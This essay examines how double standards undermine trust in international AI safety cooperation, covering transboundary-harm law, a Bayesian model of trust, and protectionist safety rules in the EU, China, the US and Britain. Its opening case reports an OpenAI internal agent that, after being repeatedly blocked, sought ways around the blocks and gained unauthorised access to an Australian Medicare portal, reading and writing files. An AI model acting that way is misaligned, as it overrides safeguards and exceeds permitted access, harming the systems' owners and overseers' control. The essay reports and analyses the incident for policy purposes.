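# How Double Standards Undermine Trust in International AI Safety Cooperation

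## Cross-border AI harms and the rules states are trying to write

A state applies a double standard when it holds other states to a rule that it does not apply to itself in comparable circumstances. Governments accuse each other of this in most fields where they negotiate, including trade and nuclear weapons, and they now do so over artificial intelligence (AI). Several of the governments that call for AI safety rules also have AI companies to protect and armed forces that want the technology. Other governments notice this, and their conclusions about each other's motives affect whether they can agree.

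States are trying to agree on rules for cross-border AI harm, which is damage in one country from an AI system that was developed, run or released in another. People can use an AI system over the internet from almost anywhere, and an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, can act on computers in countries its developer never considered. AI is also dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications, so a safety rule aimed at a commercial developer may also hinder a defence ministry.

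### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, researchers at OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, gave an internal model a question about public spending on medicine. Three months later in New York, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent was repeatedly blocked, looked for ways around the blocks, and gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He said it read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server.

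The direct damage was small. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said in Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) that the files held aggregated statistics and that the agent had reached no individual's medical data. The delay angered the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) breaks down that delay using emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The breach happened early on 19 June, Canberra time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, up to 54 days later, after going back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company then waited at least 29 days, until 10 September, to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Another nine days passed inside the Australian government before the prime minister's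 office heard, roughly 92 days after the breach.

Those three stretches call for different rules, and a notification deadline would shorten only the middle one. If the deadline runs from when a company discovers an incident, the first 54 days stay as they are, and a company that never reviews its old runs never has anything to report. If it runs from the incident itself, companies have to monitor their agents as they run, which makes it a rule about prevention. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by Albanese's own department, PM&C, judged both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting. It also acknowledged that Australia's own incident procedures, designed for malicious attacks, did not suit an event of this kind.

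Rules meant to prevent such incidents would have missed this one if they applied only to released products, because the agent was not on sale in Australia. OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), places the incident in "internal training and evaluation", and Information Age adds that the agent lacked the safeguards typical of public models. The Australian government announced on 10 November that it would write broader rules. According to McGuirk (2026), in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, a new regulator would enforce security controls at every stage of development for all frontier AI companies (those building the most advanced models of the day) that want to operate in Australia. Australia can press OpenAI because OpenAI wants Australian customers. It would have much less influence over a foreign laboratory with no business there, and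 a smaller country would have less influence over any laboratory. PM&C's officials evidently saw this, since they advised the government to attract research and training work by frontier firms in order to "maximise leverage" over them.

Then somebody has to establish what happened. Australia's signals intelligence agency could examine the server, but the developer holds the record of what the researchers asked for and what the agent tried. OpenAI offered briefings and evidence. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company itself also named other Australian bodies. OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a parliamentary committee hearing in Sydney on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) notes that its chief executive, Sam Altman, did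 not attend. All of this depended on the company's goodwill. An investigation rule would also have to work when a developer is less willing to cooperate or its home government prefers silence.

The case offers little guidance on compensation because hardly anyone had a loss to claim for. It isn't clear that the agent's conduct broke any Australian law. Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges for that reason, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review proposed a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a model that causes harm and have not taken reasonable steps to stop it. The offence would punish the company but would not by itself compensate a hospital whose systems a foreign AI agent had knocked out, and no one has said who would.

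### The duty not to harm other states

International law has an old rule that seems to fit. From the 1920s, fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. Canada and the United States took the dispute to arbitration, and in the final *Trail Smelter* award of 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. The tribunal attached two conditions: the injury must be of serious consequence, and the evidence must be clear and convincing. Canada paid damages, and the smelter had to run under a system of controls. The polluter was a company, yet the state answered for it. (Canada had agreed to the arbitration, so the tribunal never had to consider what the United States could have done about an unwilling neighbour.)

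The *Corfu Channel* case is closer to the Medicare breach than it first looks. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because it found that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. The court said that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

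Lawyers call the standard behind these rulings due diligence. The court explained it in 2010 in *Pulp Mills*, a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a factory on a shared river. A state has to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance and use the means it has to prevent significant damage, but it does not have to guarantee that no damage occurs. Under this standard, the United States would not be at fault merely because an American company's agent broke into a portal in Canberra. Australia would have to show that the United States had failed to do something a reasonably careful government would have done.

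There is no settled standard for what a careful government does about AI. One difficulty is attribution, which is both a factual and a legal problem. The victim has to show whose system did the damage, and Services Australia learned that from an OpenAI email 83 days after the event. A private company's conduct is also not legally an act of its state unless the state directs or controls it, so a victim usually has to argue that the state failed in due diligence, and Corfu Channel requires that the state knew. OpenAI may not have known until August. A government that doesn't require its developers to report incidents will seldom know about them, and can use that ignorance as a defence.

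Governments have also not agreed which tests, safeguards or monitoring amount to reasonable care by a private AI developer, whereas inspectors could measure the sulphur coming out of a smelter. Existing rules on transboundary harm may not cover this kind of harm at all. The draft articles on preventing such harm, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, apply to activities that risk significant harm through their physical consequences. Copied statistics are not physical harm and probably not significant harm. In 2015, a UN group of government experts wrote that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful acts involving computer networks, but it listed this as a voluntary norm.

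Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, strain the duty to prevent cross-border harm the most, and the Trail Smelter and Corfu Channel cases offer little guidance on them. Suppose a company in one country publishes such a model, a criminal in a second country strips out its safeguards, and the altered copy runs on rented servers in a third and damages a power grid in a fourth. Because the duty attaches to territory, the country with the servers is the obvious one to hold responsible, though it may have known nothing. The developer's country could realistically take precautions only before the release, when the harm was still a prediction, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A strict reading of the duty makes that country responsible for everything strangers later do with the model, while a lenient one leaves the victim to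 pursue states that had no part in building it.

### Where governments negotiate

Governments could settle these points by agreement, and they have several forums for trying. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) traces how most of these forums developed and how discussion in many of them shifted from risk to growth during 2025.

- The AI summits began in Britain in 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris. Leaders there can agree on a declaration, which binds nobody, and they can decline to: the United States and Britain both refused to sign the Paris statement of 2025.
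- The national AI safety institutes test models and compare methods, and they have formed an international network. They can agree on how to measure a danger. They can't require anything of a foreign company, and their own governments can rewrite their instructions, as Washington did when it told its institute to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".
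- The UN has a scientific panel, whose experts assess evidence without prescribing policy, and a global dialogue in which all member states can take part. Neither makes rules, and both leave military AI aside.
- In bilateral talks two governments can bind themselves to whatever they like, and nobody else. Britain and China have held an AI dialogue, and the United States and China have a channel for AI incidents.

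The Group of Seven rich democracies also produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. The United States was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's AI treaty in 2024, though it had sought exemptions for private companies, such as the one Australia had to deal with.

### Telling a double standard from its neighbours

Negotiators in these forums use "double standard" loosely, for almost any conduct by another government that they resent. A double standard differs from a broken promise, where a state stops doing what it committed to do. It also differs from an open conflict of interest, where a state argues for a rule that openly favors its own companies or army. Nor is it a double standard when a state treats two cases differently because they are different. These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A government can bargain with a rival whose interest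 is in plain view, but bargains are worth less with a rival that breaks promises.

Three questions, taken in order, sort most cases:

1. Did the state commit itself to something that it has since stopped doing? If so, it has broken a promise, whatever it asks of others.
2. Does it ask other states to follow a rule that it does not follow itself? If not, and it is simply pressing for an outcome that benefits it, this is a conflict of interest.
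3. If it does exempt itself, or treats some parties differently from others, can it name a difference that bears on the purpose of the rule, and would it allow any other state the same exception on the same ground? If it can and would, the difference in treatment is justified. If not, it is a double standard.

The second half of the last question matters more, since any government can name some difference between itself and its rivals. The answer is hard to check when a model has both civilian and military uses, because a ministry can say that the model serves national defence and outsiders have few ways to verify the claim.

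Britain broke a promise, though a minor one, about what its AI safety institute would study. In 2023 it pledged that the institute would research bias and misinformation. After the Paris summit it renamed the body the AI Security Institute, which then said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Britain had not asked any other state to do this research, so there was no double standard. A new government had taken office since the pledge, which explains the change, but a foreign partner that had counted on the research would still have to do without it.

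France's behaviour over the EU's AI Act is milder by this test, though it looks worse. France had proposed extending the act to general-purpose models. About eighteen months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules on them and argued for self-regulation. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised 105 million euros, and one of its co-founders, a former French minister, was warning that the act could kill the company. France reversed its position but broke no commitment, because it had only made a negotiating proposal. The three governments also wanted lighter rules for every developer, including American ones, and their conflict of interest was public, since they said openly that they wanted European companies to emerge in the global race.

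The Trump administration's position on the content of AI systems is arguably a double standard. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 criticizes international "codes of conduct" that promote "cultural agendas". In the same month, the president signed an order against "woke AI", which requires language models that federal agencies buy to be politically neutral, as his administration defines it. The administration can reply, with some justification, that any customer may choose what to buy. It can also reply that it is asking for neutrality where others push an agenda. But the order is more binding than the Group of Seven's code, which is voluntary, because vendors must comply with the order to win federal contracts. The charge of a double standard would fail if Washington would accept a European order that made American companies meet Brussels's definition of neutrality before selling to governments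 there, but that is hard to imagine.

Australia's planned standards for AI developers are justified, even though they would fall almost entirely on foreign companies, mostly American, and could look like protectionism to suspicious readers in Washington. They would apply according to how advanced a developer's models are, which bears directly on the danger. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that Albanese would apply them to all frontier companies operating in the country. An Australian laboratory that reached the frontier would come under the same regulator. The government plans to legislate in 2027, and the standards would no longer be justified if the bill exempted an Australian company or agency that ran a comparable model.

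## How a double standard lowers trust: a model with numbers

Officials in Washington who read Australia's planned AI standards can see what the rule is and which companies would bear its cost, but they have to guess the Australian government's motive. The political scientist Andrew Kydd has modeled this kind of guessing. In his model, a state's trust in another is its estimate of the probability that the other would rather return cooperation than take advantage of it.

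The numbers in the example below are illustrative, because nobody has measured what AI restraint is worth to a government or counted how often sincere governments shield their own AI companies. The example can only show which quantities matter and whether each one raises or lowers trust.

### The assurance game

Two states each decide whether to hold back on a dangerous line of AI development or race ahead, and neither knows what the other will do. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other's are the same.

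| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **It restrains** | 3 | −2 |
| **It races** | 2 | 1 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. If the other side restrains itself, a state does better by restraining itself too (3 against 2), whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it does better by cheating. A state with the payoffs in the table would therefore race only if it feared that the other side would race.

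Let $p$ be the probability that the other side restrains. The average payoffs are

$$\text{restrain: } 3p - 2(1-p) = 5p - 2 \qquad \text{race: } 2p + 1(1-p) = p + 1$$

and restraint pays only if $5p - 2 > p + 1$, which means $p > 0.75$. The bar is high because the two possible mistakes are unequal. Racing against a partner who restrains wastes 1 point, while restraining against one who races costs 3, so the good case has to be more than three times as likely as the bad one.

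Kydd then adds a second type of state, the exploiter. Trustworthy states have the payoffs in the table. Exploiters would rather race than restrain when the other side restrains, so the 3 and the 2 are swapped for them, and racing is their best choice whatever the other side does. Each state knows its own type and can only estimate the other's. If every trustworthy state restrains, $p$ is the probability that the other side is trustworthy, and 0.75 is the level of trust an agreement needs.

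That "if" matters because a trustworthy state restrains itself only when it trusts its partner. Suppose state A is 95% sure that state B is trustworthy, but B is only 67% sure of A. B will race out of fear, and A, if it knows this, should race as well. So a government that has damaged its own reputation can't save an agreement by trusting its partners.

In this way, two trustworthy states can end up racing and getting 1 point each when they could have had 3. This is a security dilemma, in which states with no hostile aims compete for power to protect themselves and make each other less secure. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, attribute the dilemma to uncertainty, since such states could cooperate without fear if they knew each other's intentions.

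### How one act changes a belief

Say a government starts out 80% confident that its partner is trustworthy. Restraint is then worth 2.0 on average and racing 1.8, so it restrains, by a narrow margin. Now the partner adopts a safety rule that happens to spare its own AI companies. Suppose 40% of trustworthy states would do such a thing, since they too have companies and voters, and 80% of exploiters would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

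$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.40}{0.80 \times 0.40 + 0.20 \times 0.80} = \frac{0.32}{0.48} \approx 0.67$$

Restraint is now worth 1.33 and racing 1.67, and cooperation fails.

Among a hundred partners of this kind, 80 are trustworthy and 20 are not. Thirty-two of the trustworthy partners and 16 of the others adopt the protectionist rule. Two thirds of the states that adopt it are therefore sincere about safety, but they lose the agreement along with the rest. The observer reasons correctly. It can't tell the 32 from the 16, and a one-in-three chance of facing an exploiter is more risk than it will accept.

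So an ambiguous act lowers trust even when most of those who commit it mean well. The size of the drop depends on how much more often exploiters commit it than trustworthy actors do. Here exploiters commit it twice as often, which halves the odds of trustworthiness from 4:1 to 2:1. A second such act would halve them again, to 1:1, but only if it were independent evidence. Three clauses of one law, all from the same lobbying campaign, should count for little more than one clause.

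Declining to adopt the protectionist rule also affects trust. Of the hundred partners, 52 would not adopt it, and 48 of those are trustworthy, so a state that holds its own companies to its own rule raises its partner's belief that it is trustworthy from 0.80 to 0.92. Foreign governments do seem to pay attention to such domestic choices. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus (2022) argue in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation* that leaders' domestic choices can shape their reputations abroad, perhaps as much as their past foreign policy does. A domestic safety rule is also a fairly low-risk way to build trust, because the country gets much of the benefit whether or not a rival copies it.

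In this example, a speech about AI safety leaves the belief at 0.80 if 90% of both trustworthy states and exploiters would give it. Such a speech is cheap talk, a statement that is equally easy for sincere and insincere states to make and so doesn't help tell them apart. A public promise can be more informative if breaking it would hurt the government that made it, which scholars call tying hands. But Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to gain.

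Accepting inspection is different because an exploiter has something to hide. Acceptance is therefore a costly signal, an act too damaging for an insincere state to imitate. Suppose 60% of trustworthy states would let inspectors in and only 10% of exploiters would. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that a state is trustworthy by six. For the partner whose protectionism had lowered belief to 0.67, acceptance would raise it to 0.92 and refusal would lower it to 0.47. This penalizes the 40% of trustworthy states that refuse, some of which will have ordinary military secrets to keep.

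The assumption that only 10% of exploiters would accept inspection may be optimistic for AI. Patell and Guest point out that if advanced AI promised one country overwhelming power, an aggressive state might accept almost any burden now and break its word later. If 40% of exploiters accepted inspection for that reason, a state's acceptance would raise belief only from 0.67 to 0.75, exactly the threshold.

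### Declared exceptions and discovered secrets

By the same arithmetic, a government seems to do itself less harm by declaring an exception than by hiding one. Armed forces want exemptions under both trustworthy and exploitative governments. If 70% of trustworthy states and 90% of exploiters would openly exempt their military from an AI rule, announcing an exemption lowers belief that the state is trustworthy from 0.80 to about 0.76, which is just enough for the agreement to survive.

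Now suppose the state publicly accepts the rule for its armed forces, secretly ignores it, and is found out. If this would happen with 5% of trustworthy states and 30% of exploiters, belief that the state is trustworthy drops to 0.40. These percentages are also invented, but the conclusion holds as long as concealment separates the two types more sharply than an open exemption does. That seems likely if the state has denied the programme, but less likely if it has merely kept quiet about a weapon, as nearly all states do.

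Discovering concealment also makes later evidence less informative. In the example, a clean record on protectionism raised belief to 0.92 because only 20% of exploiters would have had one. Once observers think that exploiters can hide half of their protectionist acts, they expect 60% of exploiters to look clean, the same share as among trustworthy states that hide nothing. A clean record then leaves belief at 0.80, so sincere states lose a way to prove themselves because of what another state concealed.

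*Costly Concealment* (2022) presents a formal model in which a state that secretly plans something hostile must give something up to maintain a cooperative front. If that is right, a friendly line that a government holds for years carries some information about its intentions, even if a single speech carries little.

### Building trust in theory and in a laboratory

Kydd's answer to mistrust is to start small. His article *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) finds that costly signals can reassure if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. They usually should be, because both types lose equally when exploited, but only untrustworthy states also give something up by cooperating.

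The first deal has to be the right size, though. If it is too small, exploiters will comply with it to earn an invitation to a bigger one, and if it is too large, trustworthy states won't risk cooperating. With the payoffs used here, if each side sees a 0.5 probability that the other is trustworthy, the first deal's stakes must be between half and all of the second's. At 0.3, the range shrinks to between a quarter and a third, but a workable range exists at any level of trust above zero. Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other's intentions, reply that such conditions rarely occur in practice.

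Yoder and Haynes tested this with 321 people, almost all undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. Random pairs of players played two rounds for small sums of money. Each player knew their own type and the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was a third, a half or two thirds. Costlier signals were more credible, as in Kydd's model. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of cooperative moves at the lowest first-round stakes and nearly 85% at the highest.

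But people cooperated much less than the model predicts. When the chance of a trustworthy partner was two-thirds, every pair of trustworthy players should have cooperated in the second round, but at most 54% did. When the chance was one-third, such pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time, even with first-round stakes in the middle range. Many of the players who held back were too pessimistic. They raised their estimate of the chance that their partner would cooperate by less than other players did, and they guessed types less accurately.

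The participants were students playing for a dollar, and Yoder and Haynes allow that officials may behave more as the model predicts. But if officials resemble the students at all, the Bayesian example understates the problem, because a government that has lost its partner's trust will have a harder time regaining it than the rise from 0.67 to 0.92 suggests.

### Objections to the model

The result depends heavily on the payoffs, which people dispute. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also treats a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, as an assurance game. Its illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for exploiting, 1 for racing and 0 for being exploited. The same calculation as before gives a threshold of one in nine, or 0.11. A government with those payoffs would still restrain itself at 0.67, despite the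 protectionist rule. Katzke and Futerman value restraint so highly because they think a race risks war, loss of control over the AI and a dangerous concentration of power even in the country that wins. For lesser harms, such as a breach of a statistics portal, an agreement is worth less, but cheating on it also gains less, so the threshold could be higher or lower.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the race as a prisoner's dilemma instead. Each state's payoff is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so pausing alone always makes a state less secure, and both sides cut safety to the minimum. With these payoffs, restraint isn't worthwhile however much the states trust each other, so there is no cooperation for a double standard to damage. But this conclusion is mostly built into the formula, which leaves out any catastrophe that would hit both countries. The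 paper justifies the omission by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while misaligned AI is a future one. Some governments may well think this way, though the argument doesn't show that they are right.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts that Robert Jervis, whose 1978 article is a standard reference on the security dilemma, analysed the dilemma as both games. Politicians don't always distinguish between the two. Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements* reports that Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans called military AI rules a prisoner's dilemma, and explains the term as a fear that the other side will break the rules. That fear is present in both games, but the prisoner's dilemma also requires each side to want to break the rules even if the other keeps them. A minister who assumes that all sides want this has no reason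 to offer or seek reassurance.

Some rivals really are insincere, and the model allows for them. When a government faces one, low trust is accurate and racing is the correct response. The model shows the value of evidence that distinguishes sincere rivals from insincere ones, not of trusting more in general. Double standards make that evidence less clear when sincere states apply them too.

The model also treats a state as a single actor with fixed aims. Kydd, in *International Relations Theory*, calls the assumption that states are rational "clearly false, as a descriptive matter", but adds that it may be close enough in some contexts. A trade ministry can protect a national AI company while the foreign ministry sincerely negotiates a safety agreement. Aims also change, because the people who decide can be replaced or change their minds. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem,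 and it means that a signal that was credible last year may reveal little about a state's aims next year. Britain's AI institute dropped its research on bias after a change of government, which nobody could have predicted by judging how sincere the earlier government was. Outsiders may still see a country's many actors as one. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company's laboratory, as an extension of American state power.

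In the assurance game, an agreement that would leave both sides better off always exists, but trustworthy states can still miss it. They may lack confidence that the other side sees its interests the same way, and that confidence is very nearly what Kydd means by trust. Ehud Barak, the former Israeli prime minister, puts interests ahead of trust. E-International Relations' *Does Cooperation at the International Level Require Trust?* quotes him as saying that what matters is whether an agreement could benefit both sides. He has a point, since two governments that dislike each other can sign a useful treaty, but they can also miss one if they lack that confidence.

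Verification can replace some of that confidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that verification lets countries coordinate despite substantial distrust. In the example, suppose inspectors have a 60% chance of catching a cheat early enough for the victim to start racing too, in which case both get 1. The threshold for a trustworthy state falls from 0.75 to about 0.43, so a belief of 0.67 is enough again. An exploiter facing a partner who restrains now averages 1.8 from cheating and 2 from keeping the agreement, so it restrains too.

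Monitoring can cost too much to sustain an agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading AI power and a rival six months behind. The pause can hold as long as its value to each country is at least the cost of the monitoring needed to deter cheating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheated could catch up faster the longer the pause lasted, and in Gan's example the agreement stops being sustainable after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. Gan counts only the resources used for monitoring and leaves out the risk that inspectors learn military secrets, which would matter most to governments that already distrust each other. Even with affordable monitoring, mutual racing remains a stable outcome in the model, so each country still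 needs some reason to expect the other to join.

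## Safety rules that favour domestic AI companies

In the worked example, a government lost its partner's trust by adopting a safety rule that spared its own AI companies. This is regulatory protectionism, the use of safety or technical rules to favour domestic firms over foreign ones. Most real rules are worded the same way for all companies, so an outsider has to work out which ones benefit in practice.

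### How a rule moves business to home firms

Compliance costs are part of how safety rules favour domestic companies. Suppose that testing and documenting a model costs 5 million euros a year, however many customers the developer has. That is 1% of revenue for a company with sales of 500 million euros and half of revenue for one with sales of 10 million. Local firms of any size have a further advantage if the rule requires paperwork in the local language, a legal representative in the country or tests at a local laboratory, since they already have most of these.

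A company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how in a 1983 article, *Raising Rivals' Costs*. Suppose a home company and a foreign one each spend 10 euros to answer a thousand queries, and competition keeps the price at 10 euros. A new audit rule then adds 1 euro to the home company's costs and 3 to the foreign company's. The foreign company can no longer sell below 13 euros without losing money, so the home company can charge just under 13 while its own costs are 11. Its customers pay almost 3 euros more than before, and it makes a profit of almost 2 euros where it used to make none.

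Unequal compliance costs matter for trust because governments often point out that their own companies must comply too. In the Bayesian example, holding domestic companies to the rule was good evidence of sincerity, but it is much weaker evidence if foreign rivals pay three times as much to comply.

Thresholds can also favour domestic companies. If a law imposes its heavy duties only above a certain level of revenue, users or computing power, the largest domestic company may fall just below that level. There can be a legitimate reason for such a threshold, because danger often grows with scale. It would look much more suspicious if the legislator raised the threshold once the company outgrew it.

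Approval procedures give officials a veto. A foreign developer may have to set up a local subsidiary or hand over technical secrets before it can apply, and then it may wait indefinitely for an answer. A six-month wait can have the same effect as a refusal, because the model will be out of date by then. Governments can also help domestic firms by postponing a requirement until those firms are ready to meet it.

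The economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, described the politics of such rules in a 1983 essay on "bootleggers and Baptists". Some American states banned Sunday sales of alcohol. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. The two groups never had to meet, and a politician could please both by repeating the Baptists' arguments in public.

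A rule can be good even if bootleggers support it, since almost any useful regulation makes somebody richer. The rule's details are more informative than who supports it. Baptists and bootleggers both wanted the shops shut on Sundays, but only the Baptists would have wanted the police to chase illegal sellers too. Where safety and profit call for different clauses, the clause a government chose is some evidence of which it cared about more.

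### The European Union

European companies mostly lobbied for lighter rules, so the EU case is more about keeping their own costs down than raising their rivals' costs. When France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in 2023, they proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. On safety, they argued that the risks lie more in how people apply AI, which the AI Act already covered, than in the underlying models. They also made a commercial argument about European companies' ability to compete globally.

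Chatham House, the London policy institute, concludes that French and German lobbying weakened the act's requirements for these models. In the final version, the heaviest duties, such as adversarial testing and incident reporting, apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. When negotiators agreed on that figure in December 2023, the European Commission thought it covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

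The two models covered were among the most capable in the world, and a French model trained with as much computing power would have the same duties. An American official could still suspect that the threshold was set to exempt Mistral. But American companies also wanted lighter rules, and had far more money to spend on lobbying for them. Chatham House puts the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels at $175 million in 2025, over 50% more than in 2021.

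The later postponement is harder to interpret. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This delayed duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and duties for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the change appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the original August 2026 deadline.

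The official reason is that companies had no technical standards to follow, and the record supports this. The European Parliament's implementation timeline, *AI Act*, shows that in May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write them. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management.

There is also evidence of commercial pressure. Chatham House attributes the EU's turn from safety towards competitiveness to industry lobbying, the wish for growth and fear of an American backlash. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that the Greens and The Left said the EU had "yielded to blackmail", while several groups to their right complained that the changes did too little for business. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) also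 thinks the act overregulates and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

The new law's clauses give mixed evidence of favouritism towards European companies. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains that the law exempts machinery from the act's direct application, though the Commission can add AI requirements through the separate machinery regulation. Germany and Italy have large machine-building industries. The law did not delay the duties on developers of general-purpose models, most of the biggest of which are American, and the Commission's powers to enforce those duties began in August 2026. American companies that sell hiring software got the same extension as European ones, and foreign machines get the same exemption, but in Washington the law may look as if it gives extra time only to European manufacturers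 and not to American laboratories.

Outsiders shouldn't infer much from the EU's postponement, because a government with no standards to enforce would probably delay whether or not it was shielding its industry. If the EU postponed the duties again in late 2027, after the standards were finished, the lack of standards could no longer explain the delay.

US officials already see EU technology rules in general as unfair to American firms. President Trump called European fines on Apple, Google and Meta "a form of taxation", and in February 2025 he ordered plans for tariffs in response to foreign measures that discriminate against American companies. His trade representative, Jamieson Greer, told Congress that "in no case can we allow discrimination to undermine our competitive advantage", as Kraus recounts. Most of these complaints concern privacy and online platforms, but the administration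 also lobbied against implementing the AI Act.

The EU AI Act doesn't formally discriminate against American companies, since European companies such as Mistral must also follow it. American companies bear more of the compliance cost largely because they have a larger market share. The US government can still fairly ask whether each threshold is based on danger or just on company size.

### China

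China controls entry to its market more directly. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before the public can use them. According to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026), more than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. No American model is among those approved (MacCarthy, 2026, *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*).

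Beijing's stated purposes include protecting users, national security and social order. The 2023 rules also require content to reflect "core socialist values", so the assessment covers political speech as well as what Western governments would call safety. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the system as evidence against the common American claim that China is racing ahead without regulation. Chinese developers do bear a burden under it, and the regulator can fine, suspend or blacklist them.

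A political test for AI models suits firms that have worked under Chinese censorship for years. An American developer would have to train its model to follow Beijing's line on Taiwan or Tiananmen, then defend that to Congress and its American customers. The Chinese state also holds stakes in leading AI companies. It has put its own industry ahead of quick AI progress at least once, when it discouraged laboratories from buying an American chip that was better than the domestic ones they could get. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the aim was to steer demand to Chinese chipmakers.

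The absence of American models is weaker evidence of favouritism than it seems, because the leading US companies officially bar users in China, so nobody can tell how a regulator would treat their applications. Chinese researchers and engineers have used American models through foreign proxies, and MacCarthy reports that the authorities tolerated this. That tolerance is consistent with a policy of controlling what the public reads. It is equally consistent with industrial policy, since it leaves the consumer market to domestic firms while letting their engineers use good tools. By July 2026 the authorities had begun telling users to remove Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that would permit American surveillance.

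Beijing controls other media in similar ways, so a foreign government can reasonably conclude that the filing system would exist even if China had no AI industry to protect. It can also conclude that Beijing has little reason to make the system easier for foreigners. An American company's complete application and the regulator's answer would be better evidence of how the system treats foreign companies than the 700 Chinese filings are.

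### The United States and Britain

Officials in Washington and London changed their vocabulary before they changed the rules. In its 2023 code of conduct, the Group of Seven asked developers to test their models for biological threats. Its *Statement on AI for Prosperity* of June 2025 doesn't contain the word "safety", as Kraus notes, and its main concerns are power grids and people missing out on the technology. By then Britain's AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute, and its US counterpart had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

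The British government said the new name reflected a focus on serious dangers, including chemical weapons and cyberattacks, which is a respectable safety reason. The government's commercial motive had little to do with British developers, since the country's best-known AI laboratory, DeepMind, belongs to Google. Chatham House says the government, which had pledged to regulate AI, concentrated on attracting American investment. Other states might therefore doubt that Britain would confront an American company, but they have no strong reason to accuse Britain of protectionism.

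The American institute's new instructions are more informative than its new name, which commits it to nothing. It now has to guard against foreign regulation and evaluate foreign models for security flaws. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has judged a model from the Chinese company Zhipu to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. A foreign ministry might discount that finding because the institute also has to guard against foreign regulation. But the ministry can check the finding itself, since anybody can download an open-weight model and repeat the tests.

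The finding appears in a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China, which makes the fullest safety case for restricting Chinese models. Some of its reasons have little to do with nationality. An American developer found that Zhipu's model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, and the committees say a few thousand dollars of computing can remove its safeguards. That is alarming, but an American open-weight model of equal ability would be just as dangerous once criminals had it. Stopping Airbnb from using Chinese models also wouldn't prevent hackers from using them.

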